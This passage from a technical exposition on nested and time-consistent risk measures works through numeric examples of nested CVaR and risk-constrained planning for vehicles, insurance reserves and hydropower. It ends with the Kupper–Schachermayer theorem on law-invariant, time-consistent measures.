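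Under some of these measures, randomizing between actions can lower the risk. Suppose one action costs 40 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, and another costs 46 with probability 0.25 and 30 otherwise. Under the mean–semideviation with κ = 1, their risks are 37.5 and 37, but choosing between them with a fair coin has a risk of 36.75. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, show that randomized policies can be strictly better in problems that eventually end but have no fixed horizon, and illustrate their method on optimal stopping and organ transplants. With a one-step CVaR, a mixture of two actions never has lower risk than the better of the two, because the mixture has to use one threshold for both actions in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, while each action alone can use its own best threshold.

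### A trip planned by hand

The earlier trip through a town can now be planned with a one-step CVaR at the same 40% tail fraction. The first leg still costs 0 or 40 with equal probability, and the town still offers the toll road and the back road. The vehicle can now also take a ferry from the depot straight to its destination, for a sure cost of 65.

The cost of the first leg is random, so it has to go inside the one-step measure along with the town's value. The planner starts with the town and works backwards.

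| State | Action | Cost plus value of the next state | One-step CVaR at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Toll road | 35 | 35 |
| Town | Back road | 60 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | (0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 30 |
| Depot | Drive | 70 with probability 0.5, otherwise 30 | 70 |
| Depot | Ferry | 65 | 65 |

The best action in the town is to take the back road, which gives the town a value of 30. Driving from the depot then leads to a total of 0 + 30 or 40 + 30. The total is 70 in all of the worst 40% of these outcomes, so the vehicle takes the ferry.

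If the ferry cost 75, the nested planner would drive and then take the back road, whatever happened on the first leg. A vehicle that recalculates a static CVaR in the town does the same, but at the depot it had planned to pay the toll after a clear first leg. The nested planner already assumes the back road at the depot, so its plan does not change. The drawback is that when the ferry costs 65, the nested planner takes it, even though driving and always taking the back road has an expected cost of 32 and a static CVaR of 60.

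### An opponent at every node

A coherent one-step measure is the largest expected cost over a set of probability models. Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

V_t(x) = min over a of [ c_t(x, a) + max over q in U(x, a) of Σ_x′ q(x′) V_{t+1}(x′) ],

where U(x, a) is the set of probabilities that an opponent may assign to the next states after action a in state x. The same equation solves a robust MDP, a model in which the designer knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them. The equation is correct when this set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent picks q separately for each stage, state and action, and a choice in one place does not restrict the choices elsewhere. Roorda and colleagues' sets of product type have the same property on a scenario tree.

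In the town example, a tail fraction of 40% lets the opponent multiply any next-state probability by up to 2.5. In the town, the opponent raises the chance of the bad outcome on the back road from 20% to 50%, which gives the value of 30. At the depot, it raises the chance of a jam from 50% to 100%, which gives 70. A jam followed by a bad back road has a probability of 10% under the designer's model and 50% under the opponent's, which is 5 times as high. The static CVaR of the same policy is 60, because a static opponent may multiply the probability of a path by at most 2.5 in total.

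Over T steps, the nested opponent can multiply the probability of a path by up to (1/ε)^T, so a nested CVaR can be far more cautious than a static one at the same tail fraction. But the static opponent can change the probabilities at a single step by more than the nested one can. On the coin-toss trip, where 1/ε is 2, the static opponent can raise the probability of "track assigned, then cost of 100" from 15% to 30% and give the other 70% to the ferry. The track then always costs 100 once the coin has assigned it, and the expected cost is 72. The nested opponent can raise the chance of that cost on the track only from 30% to 60%, which gives an expected cost of 60.

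Thinking in terms of an opponent also explains why the backward pass is exact here, although it failed for static CVaR when the planner carried the tail fraction. With static CVaR, the opponent had one tail to divide over the whole episode, and the error that Hau and colleagues found came from letting the agent adapt its actions to the division. A nested measure has no shared tail, so the opponent's options in a state are the same however the agent got there, and the planner can solve each state separately without error.

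A designer can use this reading to allow for errors in the model. On the ten-leg trip, the vehicle's budget was wrong if the true crash risk on a fast leg was 6% instead of 4%. A one-step CVaR at a tail fraction of two thirds lets the opponent multiply probabilities by up to 1.5, so it counts a fast leg as a 6% risk. A plan that meets its limit under this measure therefore meets it for any true risk up to 6%. The opponent can't raise a probability of zero, so the measure doesn't protect against outcomes that the model leaves out.

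The separate choices are also the main objection to the method, because the designer may give up performance to guard against combinations of choices that cannot occur in reality, as with the eight models for the windy road.

### Why a limit still needs a carried threshold

Limiting the nested measure instead of minimising it does not stop the vehicle from renewing its risk allowance when it re-plans. Suppose a crash on the ten-leg trip costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the one-step measure is again the CVaR at two thirds, and the limit is 6%. Under the first plan, the vehicle drives fast on one leg, which has a nested risk of exactly 6%. If it applies a fresh 6% limit after each leg it survives, it drives fast on all ten. This policy has a nested risk of 1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46% and a crash probability of 33.5%, which matches the naive planner's.

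*Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) solves the problem by making the threshold part of the state. The agent minimises its expected total cost while keeping the nested risk of a separate damage cost d at or below r_0. The value function V_t(x, r) is the lowest expected cost from state x when the nested risk from there on is at most r.

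The planner makes two backward passes. The first finds the smallest nested risk that any policy can achieve from each state, by solving the risk-averse Bellman equation with the damage as the cost. A threshold below this minimum is impossible to meet. The second pass chooses an action and a threshold r′(x′) for every next state:

V_t(x, r) = min over a and r′ of [ c(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) V_{t+1}(x′, r′(x′)) ],

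subject to d(x, a) + σ_t(r′) ≤ r,

with every r′(x′) at or above the minimum for its state. The constraint is the rule for dividing a failure budget among the next states, with the one-step measure in place of the average.

Chow and Pavone prove that this equation is exact. If the agent keeps its nested risk within r′(x′) in every next state, monotonicity implies that its nested risk now is at most d(x, a) + σ_t(r′), which is at most r, so the planner considers only admissible policies. Conversely, the nested risks of any admissible policy in the next states are themselves valid thresholds, so the planner considers every admissible policy. During the episode, the agent replaces its threshold with r′(x′) when it arrives in x′. Its actions then depend on the past only through this one number, whereas a cap on static CVaR requires two.

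In their two-stage example, an operator looks after a machine that is either working or broken, and maintenance costs money. Chow and Pavone use symbols, but the example is easier to follow with numbers. Each stage with a broken machine causes damage of 100. A working machine is still working at the next stage with probability 0.9 if the operator maintains it and 0.6 if not. A broken machine works again with probability 0.9 after maintenance and never without it. Under the mean–semideviation with κ = 1, a working machine has a nested risk of 10 + 9 = 19 with maintenance and 40 + 24 = 64 without. Below a limit of 19 no policy is admissible, from 19 up to 64 the operator has to maintain the machine, and from 64 on he can save the money. For a machine that starts out broken, the two limits are 119 and 200. (The paper's formula for the last value omits the damage of the first stage, apparently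 by mistake.)

With a limit of 19, the second-stage thresholds are 0 if the machine is working and 100 if it is broken. An operator who applied the original limit of 19 to a broken machine would find no admissible action.

### Between a carried budget and a recursive constraint

The threshold of 100 in an unlikely state raises the same concern as the case of the passenger at the icy fork, but the designer can now control how far a threshold may rise. The fork is icy with probability 0.1, the pass has a 40% crash risk if it is, and the limit for the whole trip is 5%. The table gives the largest threshold the planner can assign to the icy fork if it assigns 0 to the dry one, and the nested risk of taking the pass on ice.

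| One-step measure | Largest threshold at the icy fork | Nested risk of the pass on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 50% | 40% |
| CVaR at 50% | 25% | 80% |
| CVaR at 10% | 5% | 100% |

Only the expected cost allows the pass. With a smaller tail fraction, the planner can shift less risk into the unlikely branch and must count the risk on the ice as higher. Since CVaR is never below the expected cost, limiting any of these nested measures to 5% also keeps the true crash probability at or below 5%.

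The one-step measure does not have to be the same everywhere. The designer can count the expected damage of each action and take the worst case over what the agent observes next, which makes the nested risk the largest sum of expected damages along any path. In an episode of fixed length, a limit on this measure is the same as the recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues. The expected damage still to come is an average over the paths that remain open, so if every path stays within the limit, the constraint holds after every history. Conversely, at the end of a path no damage is still to come, so the constraint there limits that path's total. In the rover example, the path with a "rocky" reading adds 8, so a limit of 5 excludes tunnel A. A carried budget, a recursive constraint and many compromises between them are therefore limits on nested measures with different one-step parts.

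### Finding the thresholds

Chow and Pavone also give a formula for the carried threshold. Let R(x_t) be the nested risk of the rest of the optimal plan in state x_t. Then

r_{t+1} = r_t + R(x_{t+1}) − R(x_t),

so the gap between the threshold and the plan's actual risk stays the same throughout the episode. The constraint holds with equality, because adding a constant to every next threshold adds the same constant to the one-step risk. In the lottery, the best plan has a bankruptcy risk of 28% against a limit of 30%, so the gap is 2 percentage points. The winner, who is certain to go bankrupt, carries a threshold of 102%, and the loser carries 22%. The formula requires the optimal plan as input, so it tells a re-planning agent which threshold to apply but does not help to find the plan in the first place.

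Finding the plan takes the most computation, because thresholds are real numbers and choosing r′ is generally not a convex problem. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints*, restrict the thresholds to a grid and round down, so every plan they find still meets the limit. They prove that the error in the expected cost shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, under smoothness assumptions on the costs and probabilities.

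The planner has to choose a threshold for every next state, so each update has |A| × |R|^|S| options, where |A| is the number of actions, |R| the number of grid points and |S| the number of states. Chow and Pavone's test problem had three states, two actions and three stages, and its finest grid had 150 intervals, giving nearly 7 million options for each pair of state and threshold. Ten states and 20 grid points would give about 20 trillion. Chow and Pavone suggest branch-and-bound search to avoid listing every option. The exponent can also be smaller in practice, since only next states that an action can reach need a threshold. For example, a vehicle that can only crash or continue on each leg has one threshold to choose.

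### Risk-averse model predictive control

In model predictive control the agent re-plans at every step by design, so a measure that keeps its ranking is especially useful. Chow and Pavone study linear systems in which chance affects the response of the system itself:

x_{t+1} = A(w_t) x_t + B(w_t) u_t.

Here x is the state, u the control, and w takes one of finitely many values with known probabilities. The cost of a step is quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu. At every step the controller minimises the nested risk of the costs over the next few steps plus a terminal cost xᵀPx.

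They restrict the one-step measure to those whose set of models is a polytope, a set described by finitely many linear inequalities and equations. This still includes the expected value (a single model), the worst case (every model), CVaR and the mean–semideviation. A worst model can always be found at a corner of the polytope, so a condition that has to hold for infinitely many models needs checking only at the corners. They also require the set to be the same at every stage and in every state.

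Even a consistent measure does not guarantee that the controlled system behaves well, because each new problem looks one step further ahead than the last. Chow and Pavone therefore define a risk-sensitive form of stability, in which the nested risk of the squared distance from the target has to shrink at a geometric rate. They note that this is stricter than mean-square stability, the usual requirement that the expected squared distance go to zero. Their controller achieves it if there is a linear feedback rule u = Fx such that, for every corner q of the polytope,

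Σ_j q(j) (A_j + B_j F)ᵀ P (A_j + B_j F) − P + FᵀRF + Q ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. In words, under each corner model the feedback rule has to lower the expected terminal cost by more than the step costs.

The proof uses the fact that, after one step, the controller could keep the rest of its old plan and add the feedback rule at the end. By the condition above, the extra step does not raise the nested risk, and because the measure is monotone, this inequality also holds through all the earlier layers. The new plan is at least as good as this extended old one, so the optimal value, evaluated with the one-step measure, falls every time the controller re-plans. The argument fails for a static measure, because a better continuation in every next state need not lower the risk now.

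Of 100 randomly generated systems with five state variables, two controls and three disturbance values, 83 met the condition. The condition is sufficient, so the other 17 systems may still be stable. Chow and Pavone leave open how strict it is.

The control is computed by assigning a separate control vector to each node of the scenario tree, which turns the problem into a convex program. The tree grows exponentially with the horizon, which limits how far ahead the agent can plan. With three disturbance values, a three-step horizon has 27 end nodes and a ten-step horizon has 59,049.

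The controller was tested on a system with two state variables, three equally likely disturbances and a three-step horizon. The risk measure was the mean–semideviation, and each value of κ was simulated 100 times.

| Weight κ | Mean cost | Dispersion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected cost) | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 3.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 3.42 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 3.59 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
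| 1 | 3.61 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Raising κ from 0 to 1 increases the mean cost by 20% and reduces the standard deviation by 69%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how far into the tail the designer looks. If "dispersion" means the upper semideviation, as the text suggests, mean plus dispersion is 3.29 for the risk-neutral controller and 3.70 for the most cautious one, so the cautious controller does worse by the static version of its own criterion. At two standard deviations above the mean, the controllers are about equal, at 3.85 and 3.87. Caution therefore helps only in rarer outcomes, and 100 runs contain very few of those.

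Each step took between 4.4 and 5.2 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for most vehicles. Chow and Pavone report that computing the terminal cost in advance makes the calculation much faster, but give no figures. Their method puts no limits on states or controls, and they leave risk constraints to later work. The method can make a vehicle's costs less variable, but a designer who has promised a crash probability of at most 5% would have to add a constraint and carry its threshold from one plan to the next.

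## Setting the levels of a nested measure and measuring its conservatism

A nested CVaR needs a tail fraction for every step, but requirements usually come as one figure for the whole episode, such as a cap on the average cost of the worst 20% of trips. Trading desks have the same problem, because regulators ask for expected shortfall at prescribed levels, as Cherrat and colleagues note. The obvious choice is to apply the same 20% at every step. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that they expected this to be too conservative, because it takes extremes of extremes. Nesting can overstate risk by a factor of millions, but it can also understate it.

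### Two bridges

A vehicle has to cross two bridges. Each is closed with probability 10%, independently of the other, and the vehicle learns whether a bridge is closed only when it arrives there. Missing the delivery slot has a cost of 1, and there are no other costs. If the schedule has slack for one detour, the vehicle misses the slot only when both bridges are closed, but if there is no slack, it misses the slot when at least one is closed. The tail fraction is 20% throughout.

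The static CVaR depends only on the probability of missing the slot. With slack, that probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The worst 20% of trips then consist of the 1% that miss the slot, with a cost of 1, and 19% with a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05. Without slack, the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the CVaR is 0.19 / 0.2 = 0.95.

The nested value is computed backward from the second bridge. With slack, a vehicle that found the first bridge closed has a 10% chance of missing the slot, so its one-step CVaR is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. A vehicle that found it open has no risk left. Before the first bridge, the worst 20% is 10% at 0.5 and 10% at 0, which averages 0.25. Without slack, a closed first bridge gives a value of 1 because the vehicle is certain to miss the slot, and an open one gives 0.5. The worst 20% is then 10% at 1 and 10% at 0.5, which averages 0.75.

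So the nested value is five times the static one with slack and about a fifth lower without slack. Both results follow from how far the opponent may change the probabilities. A static opponent may multiply the probability of any whole trip by up to 5, which can raise "both closed" from 1% to 5% and "at least one closed" from 19% to 95%. A nested opponent may multiply the probability of closure at each bridge by up to 5, which can raise it to 50%. The probability is then up to 25% for two closures and up to 75% for at least one.

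In safety work, the case without slack is more typical, since a single crash usually ends the episode. On the ten-leg trip with a one-step tail fraction of two thirds, driving fast all the way has a nested risk of 46%, while the static CVaR of the crash at the same fraction is 0.335 / 0.667 = 50%.

Iancu and colleagues make the same point with sixteen equally likely outcomes in four groups of four and a tail fraction of 75%. If the cost is 1 for every outcome in two groups and for two outcomes in each of the other two, and 0 otherwise, the static CVaR is 1 and the nested value is 8/9. If the cost is 1 for three outcomes in each of three groups, and 0 otherwise, the static CVaR is 0.75 and the nested value is 1.

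The understatement can be larger than in these examples. Suppose 20% of trips incur a sure cost of 1 after the first step, and the others face a 0.1% chance of a cost of 200 at the second. The one-step CVaR of that chance is 0.001 × 200 / 0.2 = 1. Both branches therefore have a risk of 1, and the nested CVaR at the start is also 1. The static CVaR averages the worst 20% of trips, made up of 0.08% that cost 200 and 19.92% that cost 1, which gives 1.80. The general formula of Iancu and colleagues implies that, with the same fraction ε at both of two steps and no negative costs, the static CVaR is at most 2 − ε times the nested one.

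### How large the overstatement can be

The overstatement has a much higher ceiling. Let the one-step fractions be ε_1, …, ε_T and the static fraction ε. Iancu and colleagues, drawing on a companion paper they wrote with Huang, give a simple test:

nested CVaR ≤ static CVaR for every cost, exactly when ε_1 × ε_2 × … × ε_T ≥ ε.

The nested opponent can multiply the probability of a path by at most 1/(ε_1 × … × ε_T), and the static opponent by at most 1/ε. If the product ε_1 × … × ε_T is at least ε, the nested opponent's limit is no higher than the static opponent's, so the static opponent can choose any model the nested opponent can. At the bridges, the product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is below ε = 0.2, so this condition fails.

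When it fails, the nested value can exceed the static one by a factor of up to

ε / (ε_1 × ε_2 × … × ε_T),

which is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5 at the bridges. A static opponent can always copy the nested opponent's worst model scaled down by this factor and place the remaining probability anywhere. Since no cost is negative, the copy gives at least the nested value divided by the factor. The case with slack reaches the limit, because its whole cost lies on one path.

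The factor applies to costs that are never negative, so a designer should first subtract any cost that the agent incurs on every trip. Adding a sure toll of 1 to the case with slack changes the two figures to 1.05 and 1.25, which lowers their ratio to 1.19 but leaves their difference at 0.20. The factor also assumes that, at every step of some path, the outcome has a probability no greater than that step's tail fraction. If each step were a fair coin toss, any tail fraction up to 50% would select the worse side, so at 20% the overstatement would stay below the formula's figure.

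If the designer uses the static fraction ε at every one of T steps, the factor is (1/ε)^(T−1).

| Steps | Largest overstatement at ε = 20% | Largest overstatement at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 400 |
| 5 | 625 | 160,000 |
| 10 | about 2 million | about 500 billion |

Suppose a cost of 1 arises only if all ten bridges are closed, which has a true probability of one in ten billion. The static CVaR at 20% is five times that. The nested value is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so a planner that minimises it would accept a detour as if the probability were that high. The table gives the worst case over all possible costs. The overstatement does not grow this way for a cost that any single closure can cause.

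### The tightest bound from above

A designer who must not understate the static CVaR needs a nested measure that is at least as large for every cost. Iancu and colleagues prove that the smallest time-consistent coherent measure with this property comes from allowing every combination of the one-step probabilities in the static opponent's models, the same construction that gave the eight models on the windy road.

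For CVaR, the construction gives a one-step CVaR at every node, with a tail fraction that depends on P, the probability of reaching the node from the start:

- if P ≤ 1 − ε, the measure takes the worst outcome
- otherwise, it uses the tail fraction (P − 1 + ε) / P.

This is because the static opponent can place at most (1 − P)/ε of the total probability outside the node. If this bound is 1 or more, the opponent can move almost all the probability outside the node and leave a tiny remainder on one outcome below it. That outcome is then certain, given that the agent reaches the node. If the bound is less than 1, some probability has to stay at the node, which limits how far the opponent can concentrate it on one outcome.

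With ε in place of δ, this is the formula for the failure budget that remains after a step the agent survives with probability P. At each node, the measure is computed as if the rest of the tree had used as much of the tail as it can, and it becomes the worst case when none of the tail remains.

In the bridge example, the fraction after an open first bridge is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.9 = 11.1%, and after a closed one the measure takes the worst case. Without slack, the risk is 0.1 / 0.111 = 0.9 after an open first bridge and (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/0.2 = 0.95 at the start, which equals the static value. With slack, a closed first bridge counts as a certain loss, so the risk at the start is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, ten times the static value of 0.05.

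Small tail fractions usually lead to the worst case by the second step. With ε = 5%, any node that the agent reaches with a probability of 95% or less gets the worst-case measure, and so does everything below it. A single fair coin toss is enough to cause this, since the agent reaches each result with a probability of only 50%. From then on, the planner judges each option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, so it rates a road with a one-in-a-million crash risk as dangerous as one with a 10% risk.

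The bound also makes planning harder for an agent that acts. P is the probability of a history, which depends on the agent's own choices, so the planner has to carry the tail fraction as part of the state. A designer can avoid this by using CVaR at the first step and the worst case at all later ones. The result is also never below the static CVaR, but it can be further above it. The reverse order, with the worst case first and CVaR afterwards, can fall below the static CVaR. On the coin-toss trip it gives 60, while the static CVaR is 72.

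### Bounds from below

Nesting never overstates the static CVaR if the product of the one-step fractions is at least ε. For two steps, √ε at each is the natural choice, and Iancu and colleagues show that it is the best one when each step has N equally likely next states and ε is at most 1/N. The designer can instead use CVaR at ε at one step and the expected cost at the other, in either order, which also never overstates the static CVaR.

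With ten equally likely next states at each of two steps and ε = 5%, their formulas give the following worst errors.

| One-step measures | Compared with static CVaR at 5% | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% once, expected cost once | never higher | static value up to 10 times the nested one |
| CVaR at 22.4% at both steps | never higher | static value up to 2.24 times the nested one |
| Worst case at both steps (the tightest upper bound) | never lower | nested value up to 5 times the static one |

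The error of 2.24 occurs, for example, when all five costly outcomes follow the same first step. The static CVaR is 1, because they make up exactly 5% of all outcomes. The one-step CVaR after that first step is also 1, but at the start the nested measure averages it down to 0.1 / 0.224 = 0.45.

A designer who needs a guarantee can still use the lower bound. If the static CVaR is at most 2.24 times the nested value, then capping the nested value at c/2.24 keeps the static CVaR at or below c. This is safe for non-negative costs and overstates the risk by a factor of at most 2.24, compared with 5 for the worst-case measure. Iancu and colleagues find that, for two steps, the best lower bound always has a smaller error than the best upper bound. They also suggest the opposite conversion, multiplying a static figure by the overstatement factor to get a safe estimate of a nested one. Banks were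 used to such multipliers because the Basel rules had them multiply their ten-day VaR by 3 to cover model errors and losses beyond the VaR.

At the bridges, with ε = 20%, the fraction √0.2 = 44.7% gives the four measures side by side.

| Measure | Both bridges must be closed | One closed bridge is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR at 20% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Nested CVaR at 20% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
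| Nested CVaR at 44.7% and 44.7% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Tightest upper bound | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Only the first row is right in both columns. Unlike the static measure, a nested measure depends on when the closures happen.

### Why the factors are hard to compute

The overstatement factor for CVaR has a one-line formula for any number of steps, but the understatement factor is harder to compute. For T steps with N possible next states at each step, the algorithm that Iancu and colleagues report takes time that grows as N^(T²), so five steps with ten next states each would need on the order of 10^25 operations.

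For other measures, the problem is NP-hard even with a single step. The proof concerns measures that, like CVaR, depend only on the distribution of the cost, and it uses costs that are 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. One measure is the CVaR at a tail fraction of 14/25, which assigns an event of probability p the risk p/0.56, up to a maximum of 1. The other assigns it that same risk or √p, whichever is smaller. The ratio of the first to the second is largest at exactly p = 14/25, where it is 1/√0.56 = 1.34. The factor therefore reaches 1.34 only if some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 add up to 14, as 5 and 9 do. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves it efficiently for hundreds of large numbers.

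### Choosing the levels

The bounds are loose because they have to hold for every possible cost. A designer who knows what the cost looks like can get tighter bounds.

If the requirement is a failure bound δ, the cost is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose every step uses CVaR at the same tail fraction ε. Then a cap of

r = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/ε)

on the nested risk guarantees a failure probability of at most δ, for any number of steps. To see why, consider a step with failure probability p. It multiplies the nested measure's probability of survival by 1 − p/ε, which is never more than (1 − p)^(1/ε). Over the whole episode, the nested survival probability is therefore at most the true one raised to the power 1/ε. Induction over the scenario tree extends the argument to risks that depend on earlier events. For δ = 5% and ε = 20%, the cap is 22.6%.

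The rule is only slightly conservative if the risk is spread evenly over the episode. It allows the full 5% crash probability in the limit of many small risks, and 4.5% with a single risky step. It is much stricter on branches that are unlikely but dangerous. The bold policy on the mountain pass has a true crash probability of 4%, but its nested risk is 0.1 × 1 / 0.2 = 50%, so the cap of 22.6% excludes it.

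For general costs, the most reliable method is to treat the one-step fraction as a tuning parameter. The designer solves the nested problem for several fractions, computes the static CVaR of each resulting policy, exactly or by simulation, and picks the best policy that meets the original requirement. Because the agent keeps the same plan when it re-plans, the static CVaR computed in advance remains valid for the policy it executes.

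In the earlier trip through the town, the ferry has a cost of 65 and the requirement is on the static CVaR at 40%. With a one-step fraction of 40%, the nested planner took the ferry because driving had a nested risk of 70. At 50%, the back road has a risk of 12 / 0.5 = 24 and the first leg adds 40, so driving has a nested risk of 64, below the ferry's 65, and the vehicle drives. The larger one-step fraction lowers the static CVaR at 40% from 65 to 60 and the expected cost from 65 to 32.

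However, tuning the one-step fraction cannot make a nested planner follow the policy with the lowest static CVaR on this trip, 55. That policy chooses its road in the town based on the first leg, which a nested planner does not do at any one-step fraction. Cherrat and colleagues cite two earlier results that also show that a preference applied date by date does not optimise the static objective.

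### The controller's clock

A one-step measure applies to one step, so its effect depends on how long a step is. Suppose a vehicle drifts sideways under random gusts, and over one minute the drift has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the controller treats the minute as one step, the CVaR of the drift at 5% is 20.6 cm. If it divides the minute into n steps with independent gusts, the drift in each step has a standard deviation of 10/√n cm, and each step adds 2.06 times that. The nested risk is therefore

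n × 2.06 × 10/√n = 20.6 × √n cm.

| Steps per minute | Nested CVaR at 5% per step | Nested CVaR with product of fractions equal to 5% | One-step fraction that keeps the risk at 20.6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 cm | 20.6 cm | 5% |
| 10 | 65 cm | 13.8 cm | 59% |
| 100 | 206 cm | 6.9 cm | 89% |

The gusts and the vehicle are the same in every row, yet if an engineer updates the software to plan a hundred times a minute instead of once and leaves the tail fraction at 5%, the calculated risk rises tenfold. The vehicle may then avoid a lane that it used the day before. The rule that keeps the product at 5% understates the risk, and its result approaches the expected drift, which is zero, as the steps get shorter. The last column avoids both errors, but its fractions are right only for normally distributed drift.

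Shortening the step has little effect on the nested risk of a sudden failure. Suppose a vehicle has a 5% chance of a crash during the minute, spread evenly over time, and the one-step tail fraction is 20%. The nested risk is 25% with one step, 23.7% with two and 22.8% with ten, and it approaches 22.6%, the cap derived above for a failure bound of 5%. The step length matters little because a crash at a random moment is a single event however finely the controller divides the minute. Small gusts, by contrast, add up, and the nested opponent can push each of them in the same direction.

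Madan, Pistorius and Stadje (2013), in *On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation*, build time-consistent measures for continuous time in a model with random jumps. They prove a limit theorem that connects these measures with iterated ones, which apply a spectral measure (a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions) at each date on a time grid. A designer can use this work to define the risk independently of the grid, but if the noise resembles the gusts, the one-step levels must change as the grid gets finer.

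For an engineer, a simpler solution is to specify the step length alongside the tail fraction and treat a change to either as a change to the requirement. If the controller has to run more than once per risk step, it can keep a static CVaR within each risk step and nest only from one risk step to the next. Within a risk step, the agent then has to carry a threshold and its cost so far, as with any static CVaR.

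### Insurance reserves and hydropower

Insurers faced this problem early because they hold capital for decades against a single contract. Hardy and Wirch (2004), in *The Iterated Cte*, applied CVaR backwards from one date to the next and showed that the resulting measure is coherent and consistent in Riedel's sense. They derived formulas for lognormal losses, whose logarithm has a normal distribution, and demonstrated the measure on an equity-linked contract, in which the insurer invests the customer's money in shares but guarantees a minimum payment at maturity or on death.

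The lognormal case shows how much the level matters. The one-step CVaR of a lognormal loss is a fixed multiple of its expected value, so the nested value over n steps of length h is the expected loss times

[ Φ(σ√h + Φ⁻¹(ε)) / ε ]ⁿ,

where σ is the yearly volatility and Φ the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 20%, a contract of ten years and ε = 5%, the static CVaR is 3.1 times the expected loss. Nesting at 5% once a year gives 52 times the expected loss, and nesting once a month gives more than a million times. An insurer could not hold such a reserve. A yearly fraction of about 61% would bring the nested figure back to 3.1.

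Work on pension funds reached a similar conclusion. *Compositions of Conditional Risk Measures and Solvency Capital* (2016) uses nested measures to set the capital for a pension liability with a single payment at maturity. *Iterated VaR or CTE measures* (2017), subtitled "a false good idea?", studies a fund that guarantees a fixed return over a given horizon. It concludes that the capital "can be expensive" and that the safety level needs attention. The multiples above show why, since a level chosen for a ten-year horizon means something quite different when the insurer applies it every year.

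Hydropower planners face the same choice over many more steps. They decide each month how much water to release and how much to save, given uncertain rainfall, and a shortage costs far more than the fuel that would have prevented it. Planners in Brazil use a nested measure whose one-step part is a weighted average of expected cost and CVaR:

σ(C) = (1 − λ) E[C] + λ CVaR_ε(C).

The weight λ slows the compounding. With λ = 25% and ε = 50%, for example, the opponent can multiply a probability by at most 0.75 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 per month, compared with 2 under a pure CVaR at 50%. Over twelve months this limit compounds to 14.6, so the nested value never exceeds the static CVaR at a tail fraction of 1/14.6, or 6.9%. Over five years it compounds to about 650,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

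Neither λ nor ε corresponds to a risk of shortage that a government could put into law. The planner can only set them by simulating the policies that different pairs produce and comparing their fuel costs, reservoir levels and shortages. The chosen pair fits the system as simulated, with monthly steps, so a planner who moves to weekly steps or adds a large amount of wind power has to repeat the comparison.

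## What a time-consistent specification cannot express

The Brazilian planners could not have found a figure to put into law by choosing better one-step measures. A requirement such as "the average cost in the worst 5% of episodes must be at most 100" constrains the probability distribution of the total cost. A risk measure is law invariant if it depends only on this distribution. Expected cost, failure probability, VaR and CVaR are all law invariant, and anyone can estimate them from a histogram of episode costs. However, almost no law-invariant measure is time consistent.

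### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, determined which measures have both properties. In their setting, a new random number between 0 and 1 arrives at every step, independent of all earlier ones, and costs are bounded. They impose six conditions on a dynamic risk measure. Three of them, normalization, monotonicity and translation, are the conditions of Ruszczyński's theorem, applied here to the total cost. The other three, restated for costs, are:

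- Law invariance: the risk at the start depends only on the distribution of the total cost.
- Time consistency: ρ_0(X) = ρ_0(ρ_t(X)) for every t, so replacing a cost by its later risk does not change its risk at the start.
- Relevance: a cost that is never negative, and positive with some probability, has a positive risk.

A measure meets all six exactly when there is a number γ, the risk aversion, such that

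ρ_t(X) = (1/γ) ln E_t[ exp(γX) ],

where E_t is the expected value given what is known at time t. This is the entropic risk measure. Its limits are the expected cost at γ = 0 and the worst outcome at γ = ∞. Negative values of γ describe an agent that likes risk, and the measure is then not convex. Among all these measures, only the expected cost and the worst outcome are coherent. A designer who insists on coherence therefore has to choose between ignoring risk and looking only at the worst thing that can happen.

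Convexity is not one of the conditions, so the theorem excludes VaR as well as CVaR. Law invariance is required only of the risk measure at the start, so choosing unusual measures for later times does not avoid the result. The new random numbers are needed, because in a small model where no two events have the same probability, two different costs rarely have the same distribution. Law invariance then rules out almost nothing, and other measures can meet the conditions. The infinite horizon is not needed, because *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves the same result for two steps.

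"The average cost in the worst 5% of episodes" is law invariant but not entropic, so no later risk assessments can be consistent with it. The designer can keep this measure, but the agent then has to remember the threshold and its cost so far. Alternatively, the designer can replace it with a nested measure that guides later choices consistently, but the resulting number no longer describes the distribution of episode costs. A failure bound avoids this choice because failure probability is an expected value, although the agent still has to keep track of its budget.

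### Why only one family survives

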